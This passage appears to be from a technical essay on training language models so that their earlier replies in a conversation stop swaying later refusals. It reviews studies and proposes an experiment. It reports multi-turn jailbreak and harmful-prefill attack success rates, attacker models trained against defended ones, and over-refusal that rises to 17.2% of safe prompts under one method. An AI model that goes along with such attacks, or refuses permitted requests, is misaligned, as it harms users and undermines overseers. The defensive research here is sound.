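If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, δ is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the word less likely. The average of δ over the student's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

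Across three models, on-policy training reduced the share of answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed replies. On a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, both methods reduced the success rate from about a third to almost zero. The methods differed more when Han and colleagues trained a separate model to attack each defended one. After training on fixed replies, the attackers succeeded on 12% of requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B. After on-policy training, they succeeded on 0% and 1%. The paper gives two conflicting averages for how often the fixed-reply models resisted these attacks, 87% and about 95%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

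On-policy training also preserved much of gpt-oss-20b's ability in science, mathematics and following instructions, while training on fixed refusals reduced its accuracy on tests of these to below 10%. However, on-policy training needs more computation, because the student has to write new replies throughout training. It also depends on a clean prompt that the teacher answers well.

### When the distraction is a conversation

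In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to longer contexts. In one experiment, they put harmless facts about a notorious historical figure before a question, which can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 examples about one figure, using the model's normal answers as targets. Afterwards, it no longer took on the identity of any of the 44 people in the test, 43 of whom were absent from training. This is encouraging if precedent works through in-context learning, because it suggests training on one subject can reduce the influence of examples about others.

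In another experiment, which is closer to a real conversation history, a user rejects Gemma-3-27B's answers over 20 turns, and the model's replies come to resemble distress. Gautam and colleagues trained it to reply as it would have without the rejections, and its average distress score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 10. Training it to match internal states instead of words made the distress worse.

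But the same training raised the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when it should refuse. Training a model to disregard its earlier refusals could easily have the same side effect, and a developer who measured only the precedent gap would miss it.

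### Recovering from a bad start

Another group of methods assumes that something has already gone wrong. Lyu and colleagues trace it to a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which found that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Its remedy is to train on harmful replies that break off into a refusal:

loss = −log P(refusal | harmful request, first tokens of a harmful reply)

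Lyu and colleagues extended this to harmful text that appears partway through a refusal. For each example, their method tries 32 positions for the harmful fragment and picks the one where the model is most likely to continue the fragment instead of refusing. It then trains the model to return to the refusal. To keep the model useful, they give half the weight of the training objective to ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

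The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply in tests with fragments of 50 tokens.

| Training | Fragment at the start | Fragment inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from the start only | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training a model to recover from a fragment at the start also helped when the fragment came in other positions, but much less than training on those positions did. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the broader training led to more harmful replies than the narrower training when the fragment came at the start (18.1% compared with 13.5%).

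These experiments concern a single reply. In a conversation, the bad start would be an earlier assistant turn, such as the joke out-of-office reply that revealed a colleague's medical leave. The model would then practise declining to put the illness in a resignation letter. However, recovery training always ends in a refusal. A model that saw only such examples might learn to follow a yes with a no, so its refusals would still depend on its past answers, but in the opposite direction. The data would also need mistaken refusals followed by help, such as when the assistant rejects a trainer's request for a sample letter from an invented employee.

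### TRACE and its bound

*TRACE*, which trains on single requests to make whole conversations safer, gives more weight to the parts of each safe reply that matter most for refusing. To find them, it compares the model with a copy from which the refusal direction has been removed. If r is the difference in log-probability that the two give a token, the token's credit G is

G(this token) = r(this token) + λ G(next token)

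Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.5 and that r is 1.2 for "I" and 2.0 for "cannot", the last token. The credit is 2.0 for "cannot" and 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.2 for "I", so the first word of the refusal gets slightly more credit. In the rejected reply to the same request, *TRACE* lowers the probability of selected tokens and their likely substitutes. It also penalises steep changes in the objective to limit damage to other abilities.

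The method comes with a bound on R, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation after training:

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] B + L

- B is a risk budget, found by adding up the original model's probabilities of unsafe tokens over the conversation.
- ρ is the share of that budget at points which match a training example with the same harmful aim.
- Δ measures how far training reduced the unsafe probability in those examples, on a logarithmic scale.
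- ε measures how much a conversation can change that probability compared with the matching single request.
- L is any increase in risk at points without a match.

With invented values of 0.8 for ρ, 2 for Δ and 0.2 for ε, the bound is about 0.36B + L. If ε is 1 instead, the bound is B + L, which guarantees no reduction. Because ε includes the influence of the model's past answers, the bound assumes that this influence is small and doesn't show that the training makes it small. The bound also uses the value of B in the trained model's conversations, so a low bound doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original model was in its own conversations.

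The tests covered five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and seven sets of multi-turn conversations designed to elicit harmful replies. *TRACE* had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations, averaging 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best alternative on each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 59.9% (calculated here) before training to 27.1% after it. The published multi-turn figures for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B, presumably by mistake, so the improvement for Qwen is unknown.

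The default version also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 17.2% of safe prompts that look unsafe, up from 5.5%. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2% and raised the average success rate to 31.3%.

The success rate can fall without the precedent gap shrinking. A test conversation counts as a success for the user if any reply in it is unsafe, so a model that is more cautious from the first message will have a lower success rate. In terms of the log-odds formula for in-context learning, *TRACE* may have lowered the starting value without changing the effect of each earlier compliant answer.

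### A model that learns to discount its own guesses

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, used real conversation histories for training, but to improve accuracy rather than refusals. In their task, the user reveals a math problem piece by piece, and the model guesses before it has all the information. By the last message it has everything it needs, but its earlier guesses are still in the transcript. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems when it received them whole and 65.9% when it received them in pieces.

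The training resembles that of Han and colleagues. The student sees the conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes a final answer. A frozen copy of the model sees the complete problem in one message and scores the student's answer token by token. Lin and colleagues apply the penalty only to the final answer, because we shouldn't expect a model to give the right answer before it has the facts.

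After training on about 6,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B solved 82.5% of the problems when they were given in pieces and still solved 90.2% when they were given whole. Its average score on five other kinds of task, including coding and summarising, rose from 36.9 to 49.8, although it wasn't trained on them. The gains in mathematics were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (7.0 points) and Qwen3-4B (1.7 points). Qwen3-8B reached only 69.9% in mathematics when its teacher was a larger, 14-billion-parameter model instead of a copy of itself.

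Lin and colleagues also planted a wrong solution in an assistant turn after giving the complete problem. The original model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, while the trained model's was 89.3%. When the wrong answer came as a hint from the user, the original model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. So the training also made the model less likely to follow users' hints, which helps when the hint is wrong but could be harmful when the user has real information to add. In one narrow test where the model needed something from an earlier assistant turn, the training did not reduce its accuracy.

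*When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), a smaller study, found weaker support for the penalty itself. It trained a model on conversations about images, sound and video, with and without an extra penalty for inconsistent answers. Training raised accuracy over several turns by 2 to 3 points, but the penalty had no clear benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. The study used only one model and one training run. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on final answers from the same histories left accuracy at 65.9%.

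### The paired-history experiment

The method of Lin and colleagues needs only a few changes to apply to refusals. For each final request, researchers would build an accepting history, a refusing history and an empty one, with the same information from the user in all three. A frozen copy of the model would answer the version with the empty history, and its answer would be the target for all of them:

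loss = D(S₊ ‖ T) + D(S₋ ‖ T) + D(S₀ ‖ T)

S₊, S₋ and S₀ are the student's probabilities for its reply after an accepting, a refusing and an empty history. T is the frozen copy's probabilities after the empty history, and D is the KL divergence. A simpler loss that penalised only the difference between S₊ and S₋ would let the student remove that difference by refusing everything. The third term prevents this by keeping the student's reply after an empty history close to the frozen copy's.

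For the mock resignation letter, all three histories end with the same message, in which the user asks for the letter, explains that it is for April Fools' Day, and mentions a plan for a joke out-of-office reply in the same colleague's name. In the accepting history, the user has already asked for the out-of-office reply and the assistant has written it in two lines. In the refusing history, the assistant has declined that request in two lines without stating a general rule. The empty history contains only the final message, but because that message mentions both jokes, the model has the same information about the user as in the other two.

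Suppose, with the invented rates used earlier, that the model writes the letter 70% of the time when asked directly, 80% after the yes and 55% after the no. If we count only whether it complies, the divergences are

D(80% ‖ 70%) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026

D(55% ‖ 70%) = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.7) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.3) ≈ 0.050

Training would lower the first rate and raise the second until both were near 70%. The refusing history has the larger penalty because it moved the model further from its direct answer.

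A student trained only on this pair could reach zero loss by ignoring all earlier turns, because the final message contains everything relevant. Other pairs should therefore include an important fact only in an earlier user message. For example, when asking for the out-of-office reply, the user might say that they want the colleague fired. The frozen copy would receive this fact and the request for the letter in one message, and would presumably refuse. To match it, the student would have to use the user's earlier messages and refuse whether the assistant had accepted or declined the first joke.

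Researchers could compute the loss in two ways. The first compares the student with the frozen copy token by token. This takes little compute and gives a detailed signal, but it also penalises harmless differences in wording. For example, a model that has just declined one joke might reasonably mention that before writing the letter, but the frozen copy, which doesn't have the refusal in its context, would give the remark a low probability. The second method samples many replies, sorts them into refusal, bounded assistance and full compliance, and rewards the student for matching the frozen copy's proportions. This leaves the wording free, as the target requires, but needs far more samples. Researchers could start with the token comparison and use the sorted replies as a check.

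### How the training could fail

The model could learn to ignore too much of the conversation history. Irpan and colleagues raise this risk for their own method and say that their tests were not exhaustive. The pairs with a fact in an earlier user message and those in which the model has to use its own earlier draft are meant to prevent this. But no training set can cover all the ways a history can matter.

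The training could also make the student copy a wrong answer from the frozen copy. If the frozen copy would write a letter that reveals someone's illness, the loss trains the student to write it after every conversation history. Irpan and colleagues removed examples in which the model's clean answer was unsafe, because training on them could make a model consistently unsafe. Gautam and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as showing that this kind of training can reinforce a model's existing faults.

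Filtering is harder for borderline requests, where even experts may disagree about the right answer. One remedy is to give the frozen copy more help than the student. In a third experiment by Han and colleagues, the teacher's instructions contained a relevant safety fact, such as a choking hazard for small children, and the student learned to mention such hazards without the reminder. A developer could similarly add its written policy on impersonation to the frozen copy's instructions. People would still have to review a sample of the answers, and the developer should drop requests that the reviewers think the frozen copy answered wrongly.

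Training on paired histories is less likely to cause over-refusal than the methods above. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the wrapped prompt had turned a refusal into compliance, so every correction pushed the model towards refusing. Paired histories would push it towards complying as well as refusing. In the cybersecurity experiment by Yang and colleagues, compliance averaged 69.4% over the two histories and 75.3% when the user asked directly, so moving every answer to the direct rate would have raised compliance by about 6 points (calculated here). Over-refusal is still a danger if researchers select mainly harmful requests, or if the frozen copy already refuses too much.

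### Measuring success

The main measure should be the precedent gap on topics absent from training. For example, a model trained on office jokes, travel advice and creative writing could answer the 50 ambiguous security questions that Yang and colleagues used. The model should have a sizeable gap before training, unlike Qwen3-Next 80B.

The gap has to be small for each request, so researchers might average its absolute size, but sampling noise inflates that average. If a model complies 70% of the time after either history, and researchers sample 20 replies for each, the two measured rates will differ by about 12 points on average (calculated here). Researchers can estimate this noise by comparing two batches of replies to the same history, then check whether the gap between different histories is larger.

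Several other tests are necessary to rule out a small gap that the model has reached in the wrong way:

| Test | Result to look for | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Compliance stays at its earlier rate | The model accepts or refuses nearly everything |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | The model still helps after either history | Over-refusal |
| Clearly harmful requests after an accepting history | The model still refuses | The training weakened refusal itself |
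| A damaging fact in an earlier user message | Compliance falls as far as when the fact is in the request | The model ignores the user's history |
| Revising or continuing an earlier reply | Quality stays the same | The model ignores its own useful work |

The tests should also include a condition with a harmless exchange on an unrelated subject, to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of a change of subject. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* lacks this condition.

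One comparison model should receive ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and direct answers, without the paired histories, to show whether the pairing adds anything. Others should use remedies that need no training, such as letting the model reason before it answers or, in an open model, erasing the commitment direction. A simple instruction may achieve part of the effect, since in the mathematics experiment a prompt telling the untrained model to start afresh raised accuracy from 65.9% to 72.8%.

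Deleting the assistant's old replies is another easy remedy and would close the gap completely, but it also removes useful content. In Şenol's word-problem study, models succeeded only without their own replies in 34 cases and only with them in 5. A trained model should succeed in both kinds of case.

Forged histories can't show whether the improvement carries over to ordinary use, but researchers could test this by adapting Turn Surgery, a version of Li and colleagues' replay method. Turn Surgery replaces only one assistant turn with a neutral placeholder, then has the model generate its later replies again. Researchers could instead replace an acceptance with a refusal, in conversations where the user's next messages still make sense, and check whether that one answer still changes what the trained model agrees to several turns later.
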